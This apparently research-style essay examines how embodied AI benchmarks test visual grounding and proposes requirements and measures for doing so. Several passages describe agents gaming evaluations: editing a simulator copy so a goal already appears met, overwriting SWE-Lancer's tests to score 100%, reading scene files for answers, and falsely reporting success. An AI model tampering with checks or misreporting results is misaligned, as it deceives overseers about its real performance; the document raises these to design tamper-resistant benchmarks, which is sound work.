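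The benchmark uses high-level actions so that models can concentrate on decisions. In the household simulator, an agent can "grasp", "heat" or "put_inside", and can move to any previously seen object in the room. Each relevant object in view has a numbered box around it, and the agent uses the number in its commands. Agents did much worse without these labels. The boxes help them recognise and refer to objects, and may show them which objects matter, because every task-related object in view has one, according to the prompt.

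The styling tasks seem to depend most directly on vision. Liu and colleagues changed or removed one property in a web page's style rules, and the agent had to restore the page's appearance. It received a picture of the intended design, a screenshot of the current page and the page's HTML code. By default, it also received a human-written sentence describing the difference between the two pictures.

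| Model | With the description | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34.5% | 24.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 27.9% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4 Vision Preview | 29.1% | 2.4% |

Without the description, two of the models lost nearly all their successes. They could repair the page when told what looked wrong, but could rarely find the problem by comparing the pictures. GPT-4o kept about 70% of its successes, so the three models differed greatly in how well they could use the pictures, even though their scores with the description were similar.

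These models are now far out of date, and more recent scores come from other tasks. In *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested ten agents on 1,000 cases from 33 sources. OpenAI's Astra completed 80.3% of the 157 planning tasks, and Claude Opus 5.5 completed 47.8% of the 182 robot-manipulation tasks. Because the tasks differ, the rise from GPT-4o's scores doesn't measure progress.

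The planning score also isn't purely visual, since some tasks give the agent text or symbols. Only eight of the planning tasks were solved by all ten agents, and seven of those were in a symbolic version of VirtualHome. Answering questions about a scene is also evidently a different skill from completing a task in it. Qwen-Max, a model from Alibaba, scored 68.9% on questions about spatial relations, close to Astra's 69.4%, but completed only 36.9% of the planning tasks.

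### When code replaces looking

A web page exists both as a picture on a screen and as source code that contains most of the same information. One of the website tasks in VisualAgentBench is to find the most expensive product in a shop's competitive swimwear category. An agent could do this in two ways:

| Step | From screenshots | From the page source |
|---|---|---|
| Find the category | Recognise the menu and click the right entry | Search the links for the category's name |
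| Find all the products | Scroll down and notice any further pages | Download every page of the list |
| Compare prices | Read each price and match it to the product beside it | Extract everything marked as a price and pick the largest number |
| Open the product | Click its picture or name | Follow the link stored with that price |

The program on the right never has to display the page. This may be better for a shopper, because a program won't misread a price. But the two agents would get the same score, though only one would have used vision. The difference would appear if the shop put a new price in a banner image and left the old one in the source code. The agent using screenshots could respond to the new price, while the program would still use the old one.

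VisualAgentBench is intended to test agents on tasks that rely mainly on vision. It notes that people browse the web without reading HTML, and it criticises an earlier household test for listing the visible objects in text. Yet according to the prompt it prints for its website tasks, the agent will receive an accessibility tree, a simplified text version of the page. An agent could therefore succeed on these tasks by using the picture, the text or both.

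Their styling task is harder to solve from the source code, because the intended design is given only as a picture and an optional description. An agent might still guess the repair, since each page has only one fault and the prompt lists the kinds of property that are most often wrong.

In robotics, the side channel can be a single command. A program might get the position of the "red cube" and move the gripper there. In condition S1 of CaP-X, the position comes from the simulator's exact record, and in S2 it comes from vision tools. The program can be identical in both, so we couldn't tell from reading it whether the robot had used its camera. Fu and colleagues included S1 to separate planning mistakes from vision errors.

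A coding agent may also find an unintended source of information. If the simulator runs on the same computer, the agent might open the scene file and read where everything is. *Embodied First Exam*, by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), guards against this in its sensor-only tests by running the simulator in a separate container.

### Is an agent visually grounded if it uses a detector?

Fu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small text-only model, to write robot programs. During training, the programs used the simulator's exact record. The model's programs then ran on a real robot arm, with vision tools supplying the objects' positions. The model had 25 trials per task.

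| Task on the real robot | Before training | After training | Program written by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube | 24% | 84% | 92% |
| Stack one cube on another | 12% | 76% | 84% |

The model never receives an image, so any case for visual grounding has to be about the whole system. If someone moves the red cube, the vision tools return a new position and the arm goes there, so the robot's actions depend on the image in the way visual grounding requires. Anyone deciding whether to use the robot will also care about what the whole system does. The boundary between a model and its tools is also partly conventional, since a vision-language model has its own component that processes images before the language part uses them. It would be odd to say that a robot lacks grounding just because one component passes on words and coordinates instead of an image encoder's internal numbers.

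People use benchmark scores to compare models, which is the argument for judging a model separately from its tools. If a text-only model lifts the cube 84% of the time, an equal score with the same tools doesn't show that a vision-language model can interpret images itself. Its success may not carry over to a robot without those tools.

A detector also returns information only about what a program queries. A program that queries the red cube gets no information about a glass standing in front of it. CaP-X has an example of this weakness in a task where the robot has to restack cubes. With a simple prompt and no image, the models didn't write code to check the cubes' starting arrangement, which the vision tools could have supplied, and they failed.

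Visual grounding is defined in terms of actions, so a claim that a robot acts on what its camera shows should be tested on the whole system. A claim about the model alone needs further evidence. Researchers could give several models the same detector to compare how well they use it, then remove the detector to see what each model can do with the image itself. In their baseline tests, Huang and colleagues let models use only the helpers that each original benchmark supplies, so the scores measure each model together with those helpers.

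Sometimes the model isn't running when the robot acts. In *ACE-CaP-0* (2026), a coding agent develops programs by practicing on a real robot, with demonstrations and simulation when it needs them. The finished programs then run without the coding agent, using the robot's sensors, in 30 trials of each of eight tasks. If a program follows a cube that someone has moved, the program and its vision tools are visually grounded. The coding agent deserves credit for writing a program that looks in the right places, but it doesn't process the robot's sensor data during the trial.

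## How far do coding agents get when they must see for themselves?

In *Embodied First Exam*, Wang and colleagues tested eight coding agents on simulated robots. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 77% of 391 hard tasks when it could read the simulator's exact record of the scene and restart without limit. With only the robot's sensors and few or no restarts, it solved 30% of the same tasks. Follow-up runs suggest that poor perception explains only part of the drop, because unlimited restarts helped the agent more than exact information about the objects did.

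### One task in up to three settings

The exam has 1,156 tasks for 47 robots, from single arms to humanoids. Wang and colleagues adapted 745 from existing benchmarks and wrote the other 411. Some resemble ALFRED's tasks, such as carrying groceries to a fridge. Others involve untying a knot, opening a jar with a robotic hand or playing a soccer match. In one group, the agent gets its goal only as a picture and has to rearrange the room or move the robot until the camera view matches it.

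| | Privileged | Standard | Realtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | The simulator's complete record | Joint readings, and colour and depth images from calibrated cameras | As in Standard |
| Restarts | Unlimited | None, unless the task allows some | As in Standard |
| While the agent thinks | Nothing moves unless the agent runs the simulator | The world waits | The world keeps moving |

In the Standard and Realtime settings, the agent never receives an object's position, the scene file or the code that checks whether it has succeeded.

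A separate program, the verifier, grades every attempt. In the Privileged setting, an agent could cheat by editing its own copy of the simulator so that the tomato is already in the fridge, so it has to submit a list of robot movements, or in some tasks a program, which the verifier runs in a fresh copy of the scene. Before adding a group of tasks, the team told an agent to try to pass them without solving them, and fixed the verifier if the agent succeeded.

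The main results cover a core set of 456 hard tasks. The team left out tasks they considered easy and most of those already solved by GPT-6 Luna, another OpenAI model. Scores on the whole exam would therefore be higher, and the selection may be slightly unfair to GPT-6 Astra, which is in the same family as Luna.

| Model | Standard (456 tasks) | Privileged (391 tasks) | Realtime (54 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
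| GPT-6 Astra | 33.6% | 77.5% | 31.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 25.0% | 59.3% | 7.4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 24.1% | 42.7% | 9.3% |
| Kimi 3.1 Pro | 10.1% | 37.6% | 7.4% |

The other four models solved between 2.4% and 6.4% of the Standard tasks. Gemini 4 Argon seems to depend less on privileged state than GPT-6 Astra does, but its Privileged score is misleadingly low. In 163 of its 221 failed Privileged attempts on the analysed tasks, a content filter stopped the session or the agent never submitted an answer.

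Each score depends on the software around the model as well as the model itself. GPT-6 Astra solved 34% of the Standard tasks in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and 22% in Anthropic's Claude Code. Part of that difference may come from the adapter the team needed to connect OpenAI's model to Anthropic's tool.

### How much of the drop is perception?

The Standard setting lacks several things that the Privileged setting provides. To separate the effects of two of them, Wang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra one or both along with the ordinary sensors. One was a query that returned the position, orientation, size and speed of every object. The other was unlimited resets, with the option to save and restore the simulator's state.

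| What GPT-6 Astra had | Success rate on the 391 tasks |
|---|---|
| Sensors only | 28% |
| Sensors and exact object state | 45% |
| Sensors and unlimited resets | 53% |
| Sensors and both extras | 68% |
| The Privileged setting | 77% |

The table starts at 28% instead of 30% because this comparison uses the Realtime version of 50 of the tasks.

Exact object state added 17 points without resets and 15 with them. Resets added 25 points without exact state and 23 with it. The two effects are therefore nearly independent, and together they account for 40 of the 49 points between the first row and the last. The other 9 may come from abilities that only the Privileged setting offers, such as advancing the physics one step at a time or calling ready-made planning routines.

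The agent attempted each task once per condition, so these figures are imprecise. If we treat the runs as independent, the 8-point advantage of resets over object state has a standard error of about 3.6 points, so the advantage is probably real but its size is uncertain.

The 15 to 17 points could overstate the amount lost to poor perception, because exact state includes details that even perfect eyesight would miss, such as the measurements of an object hidden behind another one. They could also understate it, because resets can make up for bad perception. For example, an agent that misjudges the position of a keyhole can return to the moment before it tried the key and aim slightly to one side.

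GPT-6 Astra used resets to retry the hard parts of tasks. Only 14% of its successes with resets came in the first episode, while 66% came in an episode that began from a saved state. But a successful retry doesn't show whether the earlier attempt failed because the agent misjudged a position or because the gripper slipped.

### Finding the keyhole and turning the key

To find out where the extras helped, Wang and colleagues divided most of the tasks into stages. For example, the stages of putting a tomato in a closed fridge are opening the fridge, putting the tomato inside and closing the fridge again. They called a stage precise if it needs a tight fit, an exact pose or path, or contact with a moving object. A coarse stage needs only a simpler action, such as grasping an object, putting it in a container or opening a door.

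When agents had only sensors, failure rates rose from 22% to 56% at precise stages and from 22% to 38% at coarse ones. The team then took tasks that GPT-6 Astra had failed with sensors only and counted how many it solved in the other runs. It would solve some of them on any second attempt, so the team also included a run without extras as a control. The control is only rough, because the simulator no longer reported success in that run.

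| Second run | Solved after failing at a precise stage (91 tasks) | Solved after failing at a coarse stage (97 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| No extras | 19% | 14% |
| Exact object state | 21% | 34% |
| Unlimited resets | 36% | 44% |
| Both extras | 47% | 67% |
| Privileged | 73% | 60% |

At coarse stages, giving the agent exact state more than doubled the share of failures that it went on to solve. This is the exam's best evidence that GPT-6 Astra often fails because it doesn't know accurately enough where things are. At precise stages, exact state alone made almost no difference, presumably because an agent that knows where a keyhole is can still fail to get the key into it. When the agent could also retry, exact state raised the share at these stages from 36% to 47%.

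Two attempts by Claude Opus 5.5 show both kinds of difficulty. In one, it had to fit the front guard onto a fan. It held the guard 36 to 39 degrees off the fan's axis, where the task allows 5, and pushed the whole fan out of place. The failure labels give the cause as a wrong estimate of how the guard was sitting in the robot's hand. In the other, it had to turn a screwdriver through a series of poses but couldn't work out from the depth images how far the handle had rolled. It used all 20 allowed resets and reached none of the 76 poses, so more attempts don't always make up for missing information.

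Other failures probably had little to do with vision. In a ball-catching task, seven of the eight agents caught the first throw in a cup but failed to catch the ball again after pouring it out. According to Claude Opus 5.5, the second catch was possible for only about 1.3 to 1.6 seconds after the ball left the cup, and straightening the cup took about 1.4 seconds.

### Where attempts fail

Agents often failed early. In 65% of the tests where one stage accounted for the most failures, it was the first stage. When two of the three strongest agents failed the same Standard test, they failed at the same stage 56% of the time on average, compared with the 31% expected by chance. This suggests that particular stages were hard.

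Stages that change a material, such as wiping or pouring, failed most often, at 66%. Stages that move the robot's own body failed 45% of the time, and those that operate a mechanism, such as a door, failed 20%. These figures don't show which skills are hardest, because they combine the Privileged and Standard settings and each kind of stage occurs mainly with certain robots.

The five weaker agents failed before making contact at 9.1% to 18.5% of the stages that required it, compared with 2.7% to 3.7% for the three strongest. An agent might miss a cup because it misjudged the cup's position or moved the robot's arm badly, so the difference could come from perception, control or both.

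Perception is labelled as a cause of only 4% of Standard failures, but perception errors may have contributed to more of them. Other AI agents wrote the labels from videos and logs, without the simulator's record, so they often couldn't tell a wrong estimate from a wrong movement. For 47% of all the failures analysed, the most specific cause they gave was "Control". The runs with added object state are better evidence about perception, though they cover only GPT-6 Astra.

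### Three ways to control the robot

An agent in the exam can choose each movement itself, write a program that controls the robot, or train a separate control policy. In a sample of 1,489 attempts, the choice depended heavily on the setting. Agents chose movements directly in 61% of Standard attempts, usually checking the images or sensor readings after each movement. They used programs in 82% of Privileged attempts, where they could calculate a movement from the exact state, and in 97% of Realtime attempts, where the world kept changing while the model was reasoning.

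Only six of the sampled attempts trained a policy, but in the soccer match agents usually did so when the task supplied a graphics processor and training software. Across the Standard and Realtime settings, 17 of the 20 attempts with this equipment trained a policy, and the only four wins were among those 17. None of the 20 attempts without it trained a policy this way or won. The instructions also differed between the two versions, so the equipment may not fully explain the difference in results.

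In the Standard setting, the agent must work from sensors, but the language model doesn't have to look at a picture because the agent's own code can process the images as data. In one task, Gemini 4 Argon had to move a white mug. It located the mug using measurements from three depth cameras and found that the mug, at 9 centimetres across, was too wide for the gripper, so it gripped the mug's wall at the rim, with one finger inside. In a Realtime badminton match, GPT-6 Astra wrote a program that located the shuttlecock with two cameras, predicted its flight and swung the racket. The agent revised the program between rallies and won 11–4.

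In both cases, the robot's actions depended on what its cameras recorded, so the whole system was visually grounded. During a rally, though, the program rather than the agent processed the camera images.

In controlled runs, Wang and colleagues added information or resets, changed the software, or hid the success signal. They never removed the camera images, so we don't know how many of the Standard tasks an agent could solve without them. With joint readings alone, an agent could hardly find a mug, but it might keep a humanoid robot standing. The 30% score therefore reflects how well agents work from sensors in general, and some of it may depend little on vision.

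### Spatial questions and household tasks

Huang and colleagues tested the same model, GPT-6 Astra, in their benchmark, Embodied Agent Arena. Qwen 3.8 Max (listed as "Qwen-Max" in their tables) almost matched Astra on spatial questions but completed fewer than half as many planning tasks.

The two scores still have a high rank correlation, about 0.82, across all ten models. Much of that comes from three open-weight models, which did badly on both. Among the other seven, the correlation is about 0.5, and seven models are too few to say much more. A spatial score is a rough guide to which models will do well, with Qwen as a large exception.

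The planning total mixes image tasks with text and symbolic ones, so the results for individual sources are more useful. The table gives spatial scores as percentages and household results as the number of tasks completed.

| Model | Spatial questions | VirtualHome, symbols (21 tasks) | ALFRED, images (20 tasks) | ALFWorld, images (20 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 71.6% | 20 | 14 | 16 |
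| GPT-6 Astra | 69.4% | 20 | 15 | 14 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 68.9% | 19 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.5% | 15 | 3 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 65.4% | 17 | 2 | 4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62.0% | 20 | 7 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 60.7% | 19 | 3 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 51.6% | 12 | 1 | 4 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 50.6% | 12 | 1 | 3 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 48.0% | 11 | 0 | 4 |

The best seven models score about the same on the symbolic tasks but very differently on the image tasks. Qwen 3.8 Max completed 19 of the 21 symbolic tasks but only 5 of the 40 with images. The symbolic VirtualHome tasks are also simpler, and a third of them only involve switching something on, so the difference between the two scores can't isolate the effect of vision.

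GPT-6 Astra completed 15 of 20 ALFRED tasks (75%), far above the 0.4% that the original model scored in new rooms in 2019, but the tests differ. Huang and colleagues' agents have ready-made commands for searching and navigating, so they may have less visual work to do themselves. With only 20 tasks, a score of 15 is also compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 51% to 91%. All eleven of Astra's failures on the two household benchmarks happened because it ran out of budget, so it might have completed some of those tasks with a larger one.

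An agent can also fail an image task because of wording. In one ALFRED task, DeepSeek washed a bar of soap and put it in the "Bathtub", but the goal required the "BathtubBasin". A person looking at the picture would have seen the soap as in the bath in either place. Gemini 3.8 Flash made the same mistake, then moved the soap and succeeded.

Qwen's difficulties may likewise have more to do with programming than vision. In CALVIN, a set of robot-arm tasks with five goals in a row, 95 of Qwen's 200 rounds of code contained syntax errors. But working code wasn't enough for any of the models. Of the 65 CALVIN episodes with a code error, 62 later ran code successfully, and only three of those reached all five goals.

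### What the models misjudge in images

Huang and colleagues also tested perception directly. In rendered scenes, GPT-6 Astra correctly judged which of two points was nearer 96.3% of the time, but its distance estimates were off by about 10% on average. At one metre, that is 10 centimetres, enough to miss a cup. Rescaling all the distances in each image by a single factor reduced the average error to 3.8%, so the model had judged the layout better than the scale. The robots in *Embodied First Exam* have depth cameras, which should remove much of this problem.

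Moving the camera made changes harder to detect, and a robot walking around a kitchen changes its view constantly. Models saw images from before and after an object moved, in ten scenes with five runs of each. GPT-6 Astra detected all 50 movements when the camera stayed still, but missed 26 when the view changed a lot.

The models were also unreliable at choosing where to touch something. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 96.7% of the time when asked to mark a point on the correct part of a tool, such as the blade for cutting, but 25% of the time on 12 scenes that called for pulling something with one hand. Any model that controls a robot from images has to make this choice before it can act.

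Agents also have difficulty checking whether they have succeeded. Eight tasks required a simulated person to sit on a piece of furniture, and no model completed any of them. Gemini 4 Argon got within 20 centimetres of the target and gave the "sit" command in seven of the eight. In one task with a couch, Gemini and DeepSeek both stopped after reporting that they were seated, although according to the verifier they weren't. The records don't show which physical condition they had failed to meet.

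### What more steps and demonstrations add

*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports much higher scores and concludes that the model has "largely crossed the threshold of embodied competence". GPT-6 Astra completed 81.9% of attempts in RoboDojo, a set of tasks for two-armed robots that *Embodied First Exam* also draws on, and 87.3% in DexJoCo, which uses robotic hands.

The conditions were more generous, since the model could study successful demonstrations of each task before testing and prepare its own notes, example movements, reference images and code. It could also take up to ten times the usual number of steps. The extra steps roughly tripled its success rate on RoboDojo, with the largest gains on tasks that need precision. These steps continued the same episode, so the model had to repair its mistakes instead of undoing them. This supports Wang and colleagues'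 finding that chances to retry matter a great deal, and shows that an agent can benefit from retrying even without saved states.

The demonstrations also raised the success rate on four humanoid-robot tasks from 70.8% to 90.8%. They helped most when the test resembled the examples. This makes it harder to tell how much the agent relies on vision, because a stored movement may work in a similar scene even if the agent looks only briefly. In one task, though, the model adjusted a demonstrated movement for a work surface whose height differed by 4 to 5 centimetres. Running the same packages with the cameras switched off would show how much the stored movements can do alone.

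Trials on eight configurations of real robots provide more direct evidence that a model uses its images. GPT-6 Astra moved the camera to get the views it needed for its next action, which would not help a policy that ignored its images. It did well at picking things up from a table but had more trouble with soft objects, precise contact and long tasks. Like the models that said they were sitting down, it often struggled to tell whether an action had worked and which part of a task remained.

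The help that raised its scores in simulation is also harder to provide on a real robot. Demonstrations are expensive to collect, and nobody can restore a saved state after a glass breaks. According to *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, safety, mechanical limits and the need to act in time also make it hard to gain much from extra steps.

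## What must a benchmark require to test visual grounding?

A benchmark tests visual grounding when the fact that decides the correct action is only in the image. Its designers also have to show that agents fail without that fact and change their action when it changes. Existing benchmarks meet parts of this standard. In *Embodied First Exam*, Wang and colleagues tested agents without the simulator's record but never without images. EMBODIEDBENCH includes runs without images, but its list of skills gives clues about what is in the room.

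### Eight requirements

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) defines a task as valid if an agent can solve it if and only if the agent has the ability under test. A test of visual grounding breaks this rule if an agent can succeed without looking, or if it can look carefully and still fail for a reason unrelated to visual grounding. Each requirement in the table prevents one of these problems.

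| Requirement | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|
| The deciding fact appears only in the image. | The agent reads the fact in a description, as in ALFWorld's text games. |
| Command lists, object names, error messages and files don't repeat the fact. | The agent knows where the bowl is because "take bowl 1" is on its list. |
| Nobody can guess the fact from how often it is true. | A script wins by going where objects usually are. |
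| The designers report blind and scripted baselines. | Readers take a score that needs no vision as evidence of vision. |
| The same agent does the same tasks with images, with an accurate text description and with privileged state. | Readers blame poor vision for bad planning or for impossible tasks. |
| Some image edits change the correct action, and others leave it the same. | An agent passes although it ignores the image or reacts to everything in it. |
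| The agent's code can't reach the simulator's state, and a separate program grades the result. | The agent finds the answer in a file or alters the test. |
| People can do the tasks from the same images. | The agent fails because the image doesn't show the fact clearly. |

### Keeping the fact out of the text

Designers can make it a rule that every task needs an image, but they still have to measure whether the rule worked. For *Mr.LHDR*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote 102 research questions that an agent answers by searching the web. They included a question only if at least one image, map or other non-text item changes what the agent should conclude next. One model scored 34.2% with the images and 21.6% without them. The 95% interval for the difference is 6.9 to 18.9 points, so the images clearly helped. But the model kept 63% of its score without them, probably because each question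 gives credit for about twelve intermediate conclusions, some of which need no image. Separately scoring the steps that need an image would give a clearer result.

A low blind score can also be misleading, because a model might score higher after learning the benchmark's own patterns. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose checking for this before release. They split the test questions into five parts, train a text-only model on four, and test it on the fifth. They repeat this until each part has served as the test.

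On VSI-Bench, which asks about indoor scenes in videos, training raised the blind model's score from 24.7 to 42.7. Over half of the benchmark's counting questions had the answer "2". In CV-Bench, another spatial benchmark, books were the closer object in 60 of the 64 depth questions that mentioned them, and bookcases in none of 42. On MMMU, training barely changed the blind model's score, yet GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without images, probably from general knowledge. A designer therefore needs to run a strong model without images, to measure what it can answer from prior knowledge, and to train a blind model, to measure what it can learn from patterns in the benchmark's questions and answers.

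The same check would work for household tasks. A designer could record where objects are in four fifths of the rooms, write a Patrol-like script from those records, and run it in the remaining rooms. All tasks from a room should stay on the same side of the split, or the script will be tested in rooms it was written from. Brown and colleagues saw this effect on VSI-Bench, where the score of a simpler version of their test fell from 43.0 to 38.8 when they kept each scene's questions together.

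If the script does well, the designer can move the objects. Designers of question sets usually have to delete questions instead, which shrinks the benchmark. Brown and colleagues removed 54% of VSI-Bench with hand-written filters. The blind score of a model trained on similar questions fell from 44.7 to 32.0, while its score with video fell from 57.1 to 48.7, so the gap grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Removing the same number of questions at random left the gap at 12.4, so the filters had found questions that depended less on vision.

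Even if a blind model trained on the benchmark fails, there may still be a shortcut that involves the image. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) shows this in a language task where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. Researchers had labelled some examples "hard" because a model that received only the second sentence got them wrong. Adding a single word from the first sentence was enough to solve 15% of them. Similarly, every damaged mug in a kitchen task might have a slightly darker glaze. A blind agent would fail, but an agent with a camera could succeed by comparing brightness, without detecting the damage.

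### Isolating the agent and checking the grader

Zhu and colleagues examined ten popular agent benchmarks and found that seven had invalid tasks and seven had unreliable grading. In the airline section of τ-bench, a customer-service test, 38% of the tasks were impossible, and an agent passed them if it left the database unchanged. An agent that did nothing therefore scored 38%, while one based on GPT-4o scored 35%. A do-nothing script is an easy baseline to run, and it would also identify household tasks whose goal is already met at the start.

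In SWE-Lancer, a programming benchmark, the agent could write to the folder that held the tests. The tests were in a password-protected archive, but the agent could replace its contents without the password, so it could insert a test that always passes and score 100% without doing the work. Designers of a simulated kitchen can prevent similar tampering by running the simulator and grader outside the agent's container. Wang and colleagues did this in their sensor-only settings. They also deleted the expert programs and demonstrations that came with the benchmarks they adapted, so that an agent couldn't copy a solution.

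Faulty tasks can also make agents look worse. In OSWorld, a test of computer use, changes to live websites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome browser section, which lowered one agent's score there by 28 points. Zhu and colleagues recommend supplying an automatic solver that completes every task. For a household benchmark, this could be a script with access to the simulator's full record. If the script fails, either the task is impossible or the grader is wrong.

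A solver with the full record can't show that the images are clear enough, so people have to try the tasks from the same views and at the same resolution as the agent. Several people should judge each image independently. Singla and colleagues collected two or three judgments on each question, and agreement was high for the versions based on existing questions (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.85 to 0.91, where 1 is perfect). But reviewers corrected answers most often in the version written from the image alone, and this sort of benchmark needs that kind of question most.

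### An ALFWorld task, rebuilt

If an ALFWorld Pick Two & Place game uses two mugs, the agent can tell them apart only by their names, "mug 1" and "mug 2".

A version that tests vision could have two white mugs of the same shape on a counter, one with a visible crack in its side. The request is to put the cracked mug in the bin and the other one in the cabinet. The agent receives colour and depth images, and it has to write a program that sorts the mugs. A reasonable program would work like this:

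1. Take an image of the counter and find the two mugs.
2. Crop the image around each mug and check the crop for a crack, for instance with a vision-language model.
3. Calculate each mug's position from the depth image.
4. Carry the cracked mug to the bin and the other one to the cabinet.
5. Take another image to check that both mugs have arrived, and try again if one hasn't.

A separate verifier then runs the finished program in four new scenes, with the cracked mug on the left or right at random. The program passes only if it sorts the mugs correctly in all four. A program that always threw away the left mug would pass a single scene half the time, but it would pass all four only (1/2)⁴ = 6.25% of the time. The verifier also checks that nothing else has moved or broken, following Zhu and colleagues' advice to check the parts of the world that should stay the same.

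A simulator can accidentally reveal which mug is cracked in many ways. It might name the object "mug_cracked" or always list the cracked mug first. The cabinet might reject the cracked mug with an error message. The cracked mug might weigh less, which the agent could detect from the force on the gripper. If the agent learned after each mug whether it had chosen correctly, it could swap them. Both mugs therefore need the same name and weight, the list needs a random order, and the agent should not learn whether it chose correctly until it has finished.

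A blind baseline is more useful if it keeps the image but paints out the crack, so that the program can still pick up both mugs but can't see which one is cracked. With a blank image, the program couldn't find the mugs, so it would fail even if the task didn't require seeing the crack. Another baseline could be a script that throws away whichever mug looks darker. If this script passes more than about 6% of the time, something other than the crack distinguishes the mugs.

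In the text run, the agent gets an accurate description of what the camera shows, including which mug is cracked and each mug's position in centimetres. In the privileged run, it gets the simulator's complete record.

The key edit moves the crack to the other mug and changes nothing else. The program should now throw away the mug it would have kept before the edit. As controls, the designer could repaint the wall or print the same thin stripe on both mugs. Neither change should affect the choice. The simulator should draw the original and edited scenes the same way, because retouching only the edited ones could leave marks that an agent learns to recognise.

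### Three measures

Let I be the success rate with images, B the rate in the blind run, and T the rate with the text description. The first two measures are differences between these rates:

visual gain = I − B

text gap = T − I

Asadi and colleagues recommend measures such as the visual gain rather than plain accuracy. They also found that models became more accurate when the prompt merely named the dataset, so no prompt should include the benchmark's name.

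The third measure applies the calculation that Chen and Chen used for text to an edited image:

edit response = P(a′ | edited image) − P(a′ | original image)

Here a′ is the action that the edit makes correct, such as throwing away the mug on the right. The edit response is 1 for an agent that always throws away the cracked mug, 0 for one that guesses or always chooses the same side, and −1 for one that always throws away the wrong mug. Designers should report this score alongside the share of irrelevant edits that change the agent's choice and how often the choice changes when the image stays the same.

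If half the scenes have the crack on each mug, and the agent always throws away exactly one mug, the edit response follows from the share of correct choices, c:

edit response = c − (1 − c) = 2c − 1

The agent takes action a′ in a share c of the edited scenes, where it is correct, and in a share 1 − c of the originals, where it is wrong. An agent that chooses correctly 80% of the time therefore has an edit response of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Including equal numbers of original and edited scenes in the benchmark makes ordinary accuracy much better evidence of visual grounding. VQA v2, an early set of questions about images, similarly paired each question with two images that lead to different answers, as Brown and colleagues describe.

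All the runs have to use the same model. In *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?*, Lin (2026) replaced a vision-language model with one that also processes sound, and accuracy on questions about music videos rose by 15.1 points. The new model kept 92% of that gain when Lin silenced the soundtrack, so most of the improvement came from changing the model rather than from the sound.

The placement of the text also matters. When Lin added a transcript after questions about video clips, accuracy on one set fell from 91% to 81%, but it stayed at 91% when the same transcript came before the question. A poorly placed description could therefore make the text gap look smaller than it is. Lin also found that an earlier experiment on the effect of transcripts had run all 400 questions without any transcripts, because the software skipped missing files without a warning. Designers should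 record what the model received in every run.

### Reading the measures together

In the table below, "high" means large compared with both the margin of error and the largest value that the tasks allow.

| Visual gain | Text gap | Edit response | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | High | The agent acts on what it sees, almost as well as it acts on an accurate description. |
| High | High | High | The agent acts on what it sees, but perception or movement errors cost it many tasks. |
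| High | Low | Low | The agent uses some other visual cue that usually goes with the deciding fact, or the edits are faulty. |
| High | High | Low | Images help with something else, such as finding the mugs, but the agent misses the deciding fact. |
| Low | High | High | The agent chooses correctly but can't finish the task from images, perhaps because it grips badly. |
| Low | High | Low | The agent can do the task from text and makes little use of images. |
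| Low | Low | High | If the scores are high, another input gives the same answer, but the agent follows the image when they disagree. If they are low, the agent chooses well but can't finish the task in any form. |
| Low | Low | Low | If the scores are high, the task doesn't need vision. If they are low, it is too hard for the agent even in text. |

The combination of high scores, a low visual gain and a high edit response has a parallel in text, where models mostly used context that they could often have ignored. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (Srikanth and Rudinger, 2022) studied the same kind of sentence task as *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*. A model that received only the second sentence was right 70% of the time. Srikanth and Rudinger then rewrote part of the context in 600 examples so that the correct answer changed.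 Models with the full input got 75% to 90% of the new answers right for seven of the eight kinds of change, and 42% for the other.

Some invented scores for the mug task show how the measures work. Suppose that an agent's program chooses the right mug in a share c of scenes and moves both mugs without dropping them in a share h. If the scenes are independent, it passes all four with probability

(c × h)⁴

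With the text description, every invented program chooses correctly and has h = 0.98, so it passes 0.98⁴ ≈ 92% of the time.

| Invented agent | Text | Images | Crack painted out | Visual gain | Text gap | Edit response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: sees the crack in 95% of scenes | 92% | 75% | 6% | 69 | 17 | 0.90 |
| B: can't see the crack | 92% | 6% | 6% | 0 | 86 | 0 |
| C: reads the answer in a scene file | 92% | 92% | 92% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
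| D: sees the crack in 95% of scenes but often drops mugs | 92% | 11% | 1% | 10 | 81 | 0.90 |

A leaderboard with only the image scores would rank agent C first, although it never looks at the mugs. Its edit response is 0 because the edit moves the crack in the image but leaves the file unchanged. Agents B and D would both rank near the bottom, so readers might miss that D sees cracks as well as A does. D's score is low because it moves the mugs safely in only 60% of scenes when it has to judge their positions from images, and four scenes in a row give it many chances to drop one.

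Agent A recognises the crack in 95% of scenes but passes only 75% of the time. Requiring four correct scenes lowers the score an agent can get by guessing, but it also magnifies small error rates. The designer should therefore also report the share of individual scenes in which the agent chooses correctly.

### How many tasks are enough?

The number depends on the size of the difference that the benchmark has to detect. Suppose that two agents each succeed about half the time, and the designer wants an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points at the usual 5% significance level. If each agent does its own set of tasks, the number of tasks per agent is

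n = (1.960 + 0.842)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 0.05² ≈ 1,570

The two numbers in the first bracket come from the significance level and the 80% chance. The second bracket adds the variances of the two agents' results. The same number applies to one agent tested under two conditions, such as text and images, if each condition has its own tasks.

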